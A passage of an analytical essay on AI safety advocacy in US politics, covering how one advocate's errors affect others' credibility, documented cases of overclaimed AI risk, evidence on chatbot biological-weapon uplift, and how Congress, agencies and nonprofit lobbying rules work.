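Finally, spillover is largest when the staffer has no quick way to check the claim. Suppose the staffer can ask a technically trained colleague who independently judges such claims correctly 95 percent of the time. If the colleague says the warning is sound, a staffer who was 54 percent confident in it becomes 96 percent confident, and one who was 34 percent confident becomes 91 percent confident, so a gap of about 20 points shrinks to about 5. An advocate who brings a test that others can repeat is therefore hurt less by other people's mistakes.

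One advocate's mistake doesn't affect the next advocate's credibility if the staffer already knows the next advocate well, because the staffer relies on that person's own record instead of the group's. The mistake also has no effect if the staffer sees the two advocates' organisations as unrelated, though separate names may not be enough to give that impression if the organisations share a donor. Dropping a shared label also means that an unknown advocate can no longer benefit from the reputation of people who used it well.

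One advocate's error can even help another. *Sleeping with the Enemy* (Espinosa, Ilango and Zanarone, 2022) reviews studies in which a company's failure benefited its competitors because the blame clearly belonged to that company alone. An advocate who corrects a rival's false claim might gain in the same way. Experiments on radical flanks test whether an extreme group can make a moderate one more acceptable.

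### What researchers have measured

Laboratory studies support the idea that one person's conduct affects whether others are trusted. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen, with nearly 12,000 participants. In some, people played online games for money with one partner and then decided whether to trust a different one. In others, they read about everyday situations, such as asking a co-worker to keep a secret. A single bad experience lowered trust in the next stranger about twice as much as a good one raised it.

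Chou, Hsu and Myung (2022), in *Once bitten, twice shy*, found a similar effect across six studies, some of which involved real donations to charity. People who had seen a betrayal were less willing to trust someone new, but only if the newcomer belonged to the same nominal group as the offender. This is good evidence that a shared label matters. Donors also reported such effects outside the laboratory, in a survey about sexual harassment allegations at charities. The survey, reported by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, covered more than 3,100 people in the United States and Canada. Among donors who had reduced or stopped their giving to an accused charity, nearly 39 percent said they hadn't given the money to a similar charity with a better reputation. However, people's accounts of their own giving aren't very reliable.

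*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich et al., 2023) estimates that Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal reduced the annual sales of other German carmakers by 34.6 percent. But a staffer who wants to hear about catastrophic AI risk has fewer alternatives than a car buyer, who can easily switch to a Japanese brand.

In lobbying, the measured spillovers are much smaller. Lee, Lee and Lee (2023), in *The Cost of Wrongdoing to Bystander Firms*, studied share prices around Abramoff's guilty plea in January 2006. Over two days, shares in large companies that lobbied fell 0.76 percent relative to what the market would have predicted, compared with 0.55 percent for similar companies that didn't lobby. Companies that lobbied more lost more, and those that lost most also recovered most when the Senate passed a stricter lobbying law a year later. These figures reflect the views of shareholders,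 who may have been worried about future rules rather than about whether legislators would still believe a lobbyist.

Espinosa and his co-authors combined records of foreign governments' lobbying from 1999 to 2017 with the text of congressional hearings to study how legislators responded to events that damaged a government's reputation in the United States. After such events, legislators with previous ties to that government spoke of it less warmly, with a drop equal to 70 percent of the earlier average. Yet their contacts with its lobbyists rose by 50 percent. The researchers suggest that the lobbyists offered more help to keep support that had become embarrassing.

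An office that publicly distances itself from AI safety advocates may still be taking their calls, so public distancing doesn't necessarily show that the advocates have lost credibility. Unlike a foreign government, though, a volunteer group usually can't pay for research and drafting that would make the relationship worth keeping.

None of these studies covers AI safety advocates or measures whether a legislative staffer believes one advocate less because of another's mistake. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size in a congressional office is a guess. A researcher could test for the effect by telling some staffers but not others about one group's error, and then asking all of them to assess a warning from a different group.

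### Whether the unilateralist's curse applies

People who want advocates to coordinate often cite the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the term for a problem that arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done this, but it took only one who thought it harmless. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

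In their model, everyone wants the common good and independently estimates the action's value. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. Any one person can act alone, so the action happens if the most optimistic person thinks it is good. If p is the chance that any one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the action's harm equals the typical size of the errors (one standard deviation), p is about 16 percent. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50 percent with four people and 97 percent with 20.

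Meetings with staffers mostly don't fit the model of Bostrom and his co-authors, who assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. A rabbit does the same damage whoever releases it, but a meeting can help or harm depending on who attends. More visitors also mean both more good meetings and more bad ones, so a staffer's overall impression depends on the mix and not just on the most optimistic visitor. A related problem is that people who overrate their own skill are probably more likely to request a meeting. Training or honest feedback would help with that, whereas the problem in the model arises even when nobody tends to overrate anything.

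The unilateralist's curse fits better when one group can take an action the others can't undo, such as publishing an extreme draft bill that opponents will quote for years. It also has a "spoiler" version, in which everyone has to cooperate, so the most pessimistic person decides whether the plan goes ahead. For example, if a bill's sponsor wants to announce that every AI safety group supports a compromise, any one group can prevent it by withholding support.

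Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in these situations share their reasoning, discount their own estimates or defer to a majority. For an advocacy group, this could mean calling a few other groups before publishing, which takes little effort. Deferring to the majority could be riskier, because the majority may be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether such deference would have made history go better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed with doing so. But they suggest that people may simply remember successful mavericks better than failed ones.

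Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often limit the problem. A researcher can safely put forward a doubtful drug because later trials exist to catch its dangers. He expects the curse to matter most where such safeguards are missing, and gives future AI as an example. But lobbying about AI differs from building it, because a bad proposal still has to get past staff, committees, two chambers and opposing lobbyists.

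A movement is less able than a company to protect its reputation. Tirole observes that a carmaker can defend its name by dismissing careless workers, even though buyers never learn who they were. AI safety groups can dismiss their own staff, but they cannot stop an outsider from visiting a policymaker's office and claiming to speak for the same cause.

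## Exaggerated claims and what followed from them

Overclaiming means stating a risk, a finding or a consensus more strongly than the evidence allows. The best-documented cases from 2023 and 2024 mostly involve people who already knew AI or Washington well, rather than newcomers.

### A senator's tweet about chemistry

On 26 March 2023 Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told his roughly one million Twitter followers that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He added that nobody had programmed it to do so and that it had "decided to teach itself".

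He was partly right. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and nobody wrote separate rules for chemistry. But the collection contained plenty of chemistry, so the knowledge came from people, and the program did not choose what to learn.

Murphy seems to have got the idea from experienced advocates. The Daily Beast's *Senator Chris Murphy's ChatGPT Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready* cites a source who said the tweet came from a presentation by the Center for Humane Technology. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the non-profit, were already well known for criticising social media and had advised members of Congress. In a recorded version of the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, they said, without citing a study, that models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" and now did it better than many systems built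 for the purpose. A preprint that Kevin Jablonka and colleagues posted that February comes fairly close to this claim. It found that GPT-3 could match specialised models at predicting chemical properties, but only after further training on chemistry data.

Harris and Raskin also told the audience in the talk that they weren't claiming the systems had minds or goals of their own. Murphy's tweet left out this caveat and added the word "decided."

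AI researchers corrected him within hours. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told him that every sentence was incorrect, and Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's work on AI ethics, asked him not to spread misinformation, in a reply quoted by Gizmodo. Twitter users attached a correcting note to the tweet, according to Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't Decide to Do Anything*. Some of the corrections also contained errors. Mitchell's "every sentence" was too strong, because he was right that nobody programmed the chemistry in, and The Daily Beast's explanation attributed ChatGPT to "GPT-3.4", a model that never existed.

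Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and that his critics wanted to bully policymakers out of regulating technology. Experts do use similar shorthand. In written testimony to the Senate that July, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described the Go-playing program AlphaGo as having "taught itself" when explaining how machines learn from rewards (Russell, 2023). The accusation of bullying was less fair. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell (2023) regretted her tone but pointed out that she and many of the other critics wanted the same transparency rules for AI companies that Murphy did.

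The episode did create suspicion of people other than Murphy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on AI policy until 2022, told VentureBeat that he thought the senator was sincere but had fallen for "an organized campaign of fear-mongering". He admitted he didn't know who was behind it. Advocates worry about this kind of damage to their credibility, although Venkatasubramanian already thought that talk of future AI distracted from present harms.

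Murphy, the policymaker most directly involved, kept pressing for AI regulation. *TIME100 AI 2025* (Perrigo, 2025) describes an essay from that June in which he accused the leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the public and called for more regulation. The error was real, but the people who made it were a senator with a decade in the chamber and two professional communicators.

### The survey behind "half of AI researchers"

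*The AI Dilemma* opened with the claim that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct because of their inability to control AI. The speakers compared this to boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

The number came from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a small research group, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 738 replies, some of them partial. To fit in more questions, it gave each respondent a random selection. Three of the questions bear on extinction:

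- How likely is it that people will be unable to control future advanced AI, and that this will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? The median answer was 10 percent, from 162 people.
- How likely is AI to cause extinction or such disempowerment in any way at all? The median was 5 percent, from 149 people.
- Supposing machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, how likely is an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example? The median was 5 percent, and 48 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent.

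The first two answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* calls the result weird and suggests that it may be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that a detailed story may feel more probable than a vague one.

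The talk used the highest of three medians and left out disempowerment, a bad outcome that people would survive. That March, Harris and Raskin wrote a New York Times op-ed with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that included disempowerment but attributed the answer to over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Fewer than a quarter that many people had answered the question, and the survey had selected them because they had published a conference paper, not because they worked at a leading company.

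The best-known correction itself understated the survey's response rate. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a copy of a fact-check by the writer Mathias Sundin, gives the rate as 4 percent (162 divided by 4,271). But most of the other respondents never saw the question. Because AI Impacts chose at random who would see it, the relevant response rate is about 17 percent, and a sample of 162 gives a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the same complaint about the 2023 survey, in which people skipped only about 4 percent of the questions they were shown.

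More serious doubts are whether respondents think like the people who didn't reply, and whether the questions encouraged high answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the second criticism of the later survey and also points to effective altruism's interest in the subject. AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey.

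The claim looks better supported now than it did in early 2023. Based on the larger survey described earlier, "between two fifths and a half" would have been accurate, though Harris and Raskin couldn't have known that when they gave the talk.

Harris does not seem to have lost access to policymakers after either correction. Days after Murphy's tweet, Axios' *Who's schooling Congress on AI* (2023) reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had met with him, as well as with the heads of OpenAI and Scale AI. In June he took part in a discussion of AI with President Biden in San Francisco. That September he spoke at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum and told Fox Business that AI could threaten humanity's existence (*Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*). A few offices may have quietly stopped inviting him, but his public schedule shows no sign of it.

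### Extinction in TIME and in a State Department report

On 29 March 2023 TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years but had little experience of politics. He wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues", including himself, thought building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called for an international agreement to end all large training runs, and wrote that states should enforce it and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

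The statement was accurate about his own opinion, but its description of expert opinion was hard to check because "many" and "steeped in these issues" don't specify how many people he meant or which ones. The median respondent in the AI Impacts survey was far less pessimistic.

Within days, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the article at a White House briefing. He left out the qualification "most likely" and told press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre that an expert was warning that without an indefinite pause on AI, "literally everyone on earth will die". Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* records laughter at that point, and *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) reports that Jean-Pierre laughed too. According to Mitchell, she then answered that the government had a "comprehensive process in place".

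The laughter is weak evidence that blunt warnings backfire, although people who hold that view sometimes cite it. Five weeks later, the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a meeting about risk, and Biden signed his executive order in October. These events don't show that the article helped, but they make it hard to argue that it stopped the White House from engaging with AI risk. The sentence about airstrikes has probably done more lasting harm, because opponents can quote it without explaining that Yudkowsky was describing how governments would enforce a treaty.

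A milder version of the same claim still gets a hostile reception when it comes from inside the industry. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Evan Hubinger posted his estimate in September 2026, many people treated it as either a terrible communications blunder or deliberate marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. Axios pointed out that senior figures in AI had been giving similar numbers for years. Hubinger's technical experience evidently didn't protect him from ridicule, and his job at Anthropic gave critics a financial motive to suspect.

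In November 2022 the State Department gave Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, a $250,000 contract to study the security risks of advanced AI. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who ran the firm, wrote the resulting plan with Mark Beall, now of the AI Policy Network. They published it in March 2024 as *Defense in Depth*. In the worst case, they wrote, advanced AI could pose "an extinction-level threat to the human species". They wanted Congress to outlaw using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, and to consider prison for anyone who published a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system).

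The report drew on conversations with more than 200 officials, experts and AI company employees, and much of it rested on what employees said anonymously. When asked, some of these employees put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4 and 20 percent. The report described these figures as informal and probably biased, but CNN included them in its coverage.

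No such incident happened in 2024, but this is only weak evidence against the estimates, because even with a true chance of 20 percent, four years in five would pass without one. A staffer who had considered the 20 percent figure and no risk at all equally likely should have lowered the probability of the higher figure only from 50 percent to about 44 percent after that year. The problem with the estimates was always that nobody could see how the employees had arrived at them.

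A State Department spokesperson said that the report didn't represent the government's views. Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was very unlikely to adopt the limit on training. It didn't adopt the limit, but there is no sign that the report turned any office against its authors. Beall went on to lobby Congress, and it is hard to call him inexperienced after his years at the Defense Department. Asking for a measure that can't pass can be a mistake or a bargaining position, but the authors said they were describing what the risk required.

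### Whether chatbots help people make biological weapons

Claims about biological weapons had more influence on policy than any of these, partly because they gave legislators a specific harm to prevent. These claims matter most for open models, whose developers publish the weights. A company that runs its own model can monitor users and block dangerous answers, but once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards with a little further training. The developer can't recall those copies.

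In June 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a respected biologist at MIT, and several colleagues described an exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. That October another team including Esvelt reported a similar exercise with Llama 2, an open model whose safeguards they had removed. The model gave some participants nearly all the key information about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus.

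Neither exercise included a group that used only the internet, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot gave the students anything that an ordinary search wouldn't have. Someone who knows the steps may also still be unable to carry them out in a laboratory.

In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on open models that Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. He found that none gave good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best came from Anthropic and depended on data that nobody outside the company could inspect. The rest led back to a single experiment without a control group. He argued that the long list of references created an illusion of evidence.

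*Propaganda or Science* was fair about the evidence but less fair about the paper by Seger and her colleagues, which it described as arguing for a ban. The paper had argued that some highly capable future models might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. One commenter on the critique agreed that nobody had done the controlled experiments and that several papers had made sloppy claims, but thought it exaggerated in places and understated the case for concern.

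Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that November that AI researchers had shared the post widely. When Semafor asked about more than 150 hours of testing that the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific had done on Claude, Anthropic declined to say more about the findings. On the EA Forum, people discussing *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* were more worried about the accusation that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had paid for poor science. One thought fear of biological attacks might have been a significant reason for British and American action on AI. Here an anonymous amateur was correcting professionals at established institutions.

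The first studies with control groups supported the sceptics. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation published a study by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest in which small teams acting as attackers spent seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Three months earlier the same researchers had published preliminary findings that chatbots might help plan such an attack, and newspapers had reported them as a warning. Also in January 2024, OpenAI published a test of 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students, who answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but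 neither gain was statistically significant.

By then the claim had influenced policy. Biden's order of October 2023 covered models that could substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts" to make biological and other weapons. It also required the Commerce Department to study open models. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict them, and recommended monitoring instead. Officials had taken the warning seriously and examined the evidence before choosing a modest response, which is roughly what a government ought to do with an uncertain warning. The episode isn't evidence that they trusted biosecurity advocates any less afterward.

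Sceptics could still make a good case that autumn. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) questioned headlines suggesting that AI had put sophisticated biological weapons within anyone's reach. An article in The Decoder argued that chatbots mostly repeat existing information and that specialised biology programs deserve more concern.

Stronger evidence came in 2025. Jasper Götting and colleagues gave expert virologists difficult questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialities, and the experts answered about 22 percent correctly. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey of biosecurity and biology experts, the median expert expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on this test until after 2030. Further testing indicated that a model had done so by April 2025.

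That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July, when it classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology. By February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology.

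These statements are also easy to exaggerate. A model counts as reaching a threshold when the company decides to treat it as dangerous. Anthropic said it hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies were acting as a precaution, based on tests they had largely chosen themselves.

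The best direct test so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a moderate handicap to a large advantage.

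A staffer could draw opposite conclusions from the virology test and the trial. The test shows that models can answer questions experts find hard, but novices in the trial who had the same generation of models still mostly failed at the lab work. These results are compatible, because a novice may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to use a correct answer. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the real risk depends on whom the tools help most. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats estimating risk from test results as a separate problem that requires knowing, among other things, how many people would attempt an attack.

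The claim about open models has gained less support than the claim about AI in general. In August 2025 OpenAI deliberately trained its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous in biology as it could manage, and reported that the result still fell short of its High risk threshold. This gives limited comfort, because open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by only several months to a year. Still, an advocate who told a staffer in 2023 that open models *already* helped people make biological weapons had no good evidence for it, and none has emerged since. It was reasonable to forecast that they might do so within a few years, and that forecast remains partly unresolved.

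### How people respond to false alarms

Researchers have studied the effect of false alarms most closely for tornadoes, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties across areas with different false alarm rates. A tornado killed between 12 and 29 percent more people and injured between 14 and 32 percent more where the recent false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. They controlled for storm strength and local population, so the most likely explanation is that people had become slower to take shelter. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings.

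Surveys of people's behaviour have had different results. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual false alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they took shelter. People had little idea what the rate was. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they protected themselves. People may not act in a storm the way they say they do, so this doesn't invalidate the casualty figures, but it makes the size of the effect doubtful.

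Laboratory experiments suggest that people notice false alarms when they can see the results. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave participants alarms of varying reliability while they worked on another task. About 90 percent of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer program. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding a probability of freezing led them to follow it more often and make better decisions.

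That last result suggests that a warning should come with a probability, which is awkward for advocates because extinction probabilities are among the hardest claims to defend to a staffer. The participants could check the forecast against the temperature the next morning, but a staffer can't check an extinction probability that way. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a smaller prediction with a date, such as when a model will pass a particular test. An advocate who had made several of these and got most of them right would have a record to show.

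Tornado warnings also come from a single official service, many times a year, and everyone knows within the hour whether the storm arrived. AI warnings come from dozens of groups, and it may take decades to learn whether the most serious ones were right. A staffer may therefore never learn to distrust them the way people learn to distrust a faulty siren, but advocates also rarely benefit from a warning that comes true.

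### False alarms or early warnings

Critics who call the warnings of 2023 false alarms can cite predictions whose dates have passed. *The AI Dilemma* told audiences that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that whoever had the most computing power would win from then on. It also said that voice and video identity checks would stop working in 2023. Elections have continued without computing power obviously deciding them, and banks still use video checks, although fraud using copied voices has become a real problem. No chatbot is known to have caused an epidemic. Replying that the danger is still coming doesn't help, because a warning with no date can't be proved wrong.

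Other warnings have held up well. In the same talk, Harris and Raskin predicted that AI would reach expert level on a test of competition mathematics by the end of 2023. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95 percent on that test in September 2024, less than a year later than they had predicted. Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might be able to fill in the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. His company tightened its safeguards 22 months later. That gives his forecast some support, though he ran the company that made that decision, and the Hong trial suggests that most of the steps were still missing for novices. The experts who expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030 made a larger error by underestimating its progress.

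Whether a warning was false or early mostly depends on whether it described the present or predicted the future. Claims about what AI could already do in 2023 were often wrong, and they remain wrong even if later models can do those things. Forecasts of what it might do within a few years have held up better, and people who dismissed them as science fiction should explain why they did. But a forecast easily turns into a claim about the present as people repeat it. A staffer who remembers hearing in 2023 that chatbots could make a pandemic has reason to feel misled, even if the advocate said "soon".

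## Mistakes about how Congress and federal agencies work

An accurate warning does little good if the person who hears it can't act on it. Most congressional offices have no say over most bills, and those that do have a say can use it only at certain times of year. Federal agencies can often move faster, but only within the powers Congress has given them. Newcomers often don't know whom to see or when, and even a staffer who can't judge a forecast about AI can notice this within minutes.

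### Getting a member to sponsor a bill

Anyone can write a bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce it. Members introduced roughly 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and fewer than 300 became law, so a member who sponsors an advocate's bill is usually spending time on a bill that will fail.

The simplest mistake is to arrive without a request. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses meetings Akash held in the spring of 2023, at which many staffers asked for draft legislation. Akash was working on a project for the Center for AI Safety and had almost no political experience outside university. Akash had ideas for licensing the most advanced AI systems but no draft bill, and began handing out a one-page summary only halfway through the trip. In hindsight, Akash would have brought both the bill and the summary from the start.

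Bringing draft bill text doesn't help much if no member will sponsor it. Green-Lowe writes that staffers often asked the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) what some other group thought of its proposals, and which part of the public it represented. At times CAIP had nobody assigned to build those relationships, and he says it lost credibility when it couldn't answer well. A proposal can also be too broad to attract a sponsor. Mondaq's *How AI governance is being built in real time* predicts that Congress will keep preferring narrow bills about particular risks to a comprehensive AI law.

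Advocates who want to write their own bill can overlook one that already has a sponsor. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act of 2024 would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, so that a terrorist couldn't simply order a dangerous sequence by post. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it, so established groups missed the chance as well as inexperienced ones. Green-Lowe thinks the lack of other endorsements suggested to Congress that experts didn't consider the risk important.

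### Committees and their chairs

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber's presiding officer sends it to a committee, usually on the advice of a nonpartisan official called the parliamentarian. No committee deals only with AI. In the House, an AI bill might go to the committee for science, commerce, the judiciary or homeland security, depending on what it would do. Some bills go to several committees, and any one of them can hold a bill up.

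The chair, who always comes from the majority party, decides which bills the committee will consider. Most bills die because the chair never schedules them. Members can bypass the chair, but only with a lot of support. In the House, for example, 218 members must sign a petition to force a bill out of committee, which is more support than a new advocate is likely to have.

A beginner can hold dozens of pleasant meetings with offices that have no role in the relevant bill. One reader of the interview with Akash objected that it never used the words "committee" or "chair", and argued that a fifth of members hold more than 80 percent of the power. The offices of the weakest members are the easiest to visit, so an advocate with a long list of meetings may only have been talking to the wrong people. Akash agreed that committees are extremely important, especially for passing a specific bill, and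 added that a bill also needs at least one committee member who treats it as a priority.

The reader gave no source for the 80 percent figure, had left domestic AI policy more than three years earlier, and admitted not knowing where in Congress AI policy was made. Akash may also have considered committees in Washington without mentioning them in the interview. But Akash's own figures fit the objection fairly well. Only about 10 percent of the offices were thinking of leading or joining in AI legislation. About four staffers cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help, and Akash thought most of the trip's value came from finding people like them. Akash might have found them sooner by starting from committee lists, although in early 2023 it wasn't obvious which committees would take up AI.

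This mistake mostly wastes the advocate's time and is easy to correct. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* now advises volunteers to look up a legislator's committees, sponsored bills and past statements about AI before a meeting, and to connect their request to the legislator's priorities.

Even a well-prepared advocate's list of the right offices goes out of date when a chamber changes hands, because every committee in it gets a new chair and the new majority may create new committees. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu were pushing for a House select committee on AI, with subpoena power, if Democrats regained the chamber. Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may resist giving up part of their role, so an advocate who praises the idea in the wrong office could easily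 cause offence.

LaCasse also describes talks in September 2026 among Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on an AI safety bill. Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Thune, as majority leader, controlled what reached the Senate floor. An advocate with good relationships in 50 other offices would probably have had little influence on the bill's text.

### Markup, must-pass bills and the floor

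If the chair takes up a bill, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting where members propose amendments and vote on whether to advance the bill. The chair's staff have usually negotiated most of the text with other offices before the markup. An advocate who proposes a rewrite that week is asking them to reopen that agreement, though a committee member may still offer a small amendment.

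A bill that a committee has approved may still be far from becoming law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved several bipartisan AI bills in 2024, but that Congress ended without passing them. Any bill that hasn't passed by the end of a two-year Congress dies, and its supporters have to get it reintroduced and start again. In 2025 CAIP was planning to press for reintroduction.

Party leaders decide which of the surviving bills get a floor vote by the whole chamber. Senators usually need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so most bills need support from both parties. By this stage an advocate can help find votes but is unlikely to change the wording.

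Congress passes many AI measures without a separate floor vote by including them in larger bills that it has to pass, mainly the annual defence authorisation act and the bills that fund the government. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related measures that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and most came from defence authorisation acts. That route suits provisions about the military or national security better than general rules for AI companies.

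Newcomers often make their requests too late. Congressional offices collect requests for the defence and funding bills early in the year, and a few senior members settle the final defence text in private, often in December. An advocate who first learns of the defence bill from news reports of the final deal is most of a year late. Several offices invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for the 2026 bills, and it submitted 15 proposals in time to be considered. But CAIP closed before Congress finished either bill, so it could not defend its proposals when negotiators chose what to keep.

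### How an agency makes a rule

An agency that is still gathering ideas may publish a request for comment, which doesn't commit it to anything. If it decides to regulate, it normally publishes the text of a proposed rule and gives the public a month or two to respond. It then has to consider the comments and explain its decisions when it issues the final rule. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection.

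Akash's trip to Washington grew out of a 2023 request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, on how to hold AI developers accountable. Akash helped write a reply of more than 20 pages about licensing and later wished it had been much shorter. The agency received over 1,400 comments. More importantly, the agency mainly advises the president and had no power to license AI, so even a perfect reply could only have influenced a report, which came out in March 2024. The comment did give Akash a reason to ask staffers for a meeting, which may have been its main use.

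Detailed comments matter most while a rule is still a proposal. Useful comments give the agency's lawyers something to answer, such as a cost estimate, a gap in a definition or better wording. Sending more copies of the same letter doesn't add arguments. Once the rule is final, opponents can generally only sue, ask the agency to start again or go to Congress.

Even a good comment on a proposed rule can have no effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results every quarter. The proposal relied on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule.

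The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) made 13 filings with agencies in about two years. Its *Jason Green-Lowe* page lists a March 2025 letter asking the Office of Management and Budget to support testing of the AI systems the government buys. This was a sensible target because the government can set many conditions on its own purchases without a new law.

### What US law lets an advocacy group do

Many AI safety groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, but the group must not devote a substantial part of its effort to lobbying and must never support or oppose a candidate. "Substantial" is vague, so charities can choose a fixed formula instead. They may spend 20 percent of their first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a limit of $1 million a year. They may spend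 at most a quarter of this allowance on urging the public to contact legislators.

Beginners can think these limits are stricter or looser than they are. Lobbying under this formula generally means taking a position on specific legislation. A charity can explain AI risk to congressional staffers as often as it likes, and it can comment on a proposed agency rule, because a rule isn't legislation. Charity employees who think they can't talk to Congress at all will stay away unnecessarily. But asking a staffer to support a particular bill counts as lobbying, even if the visitor calls it education.

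A group under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and can endorse candidates, provided elections aren't its main activity, but donors can't deduct their gifts. CAIP chose this status. Its minimum budget in 2025 was about $1.6 million a year, and the formula would have allowed a charity of that size to spend $230,000 on lobbying. CAIP estimated that about 40 percent of its work was suitable for a charity, which left roughly $960,000 worth of work that wasn't. It was setting up a sister charity for the suitable work, but the tax authorities were slow to approve it, and a donor's pledge was on hold until they decided.

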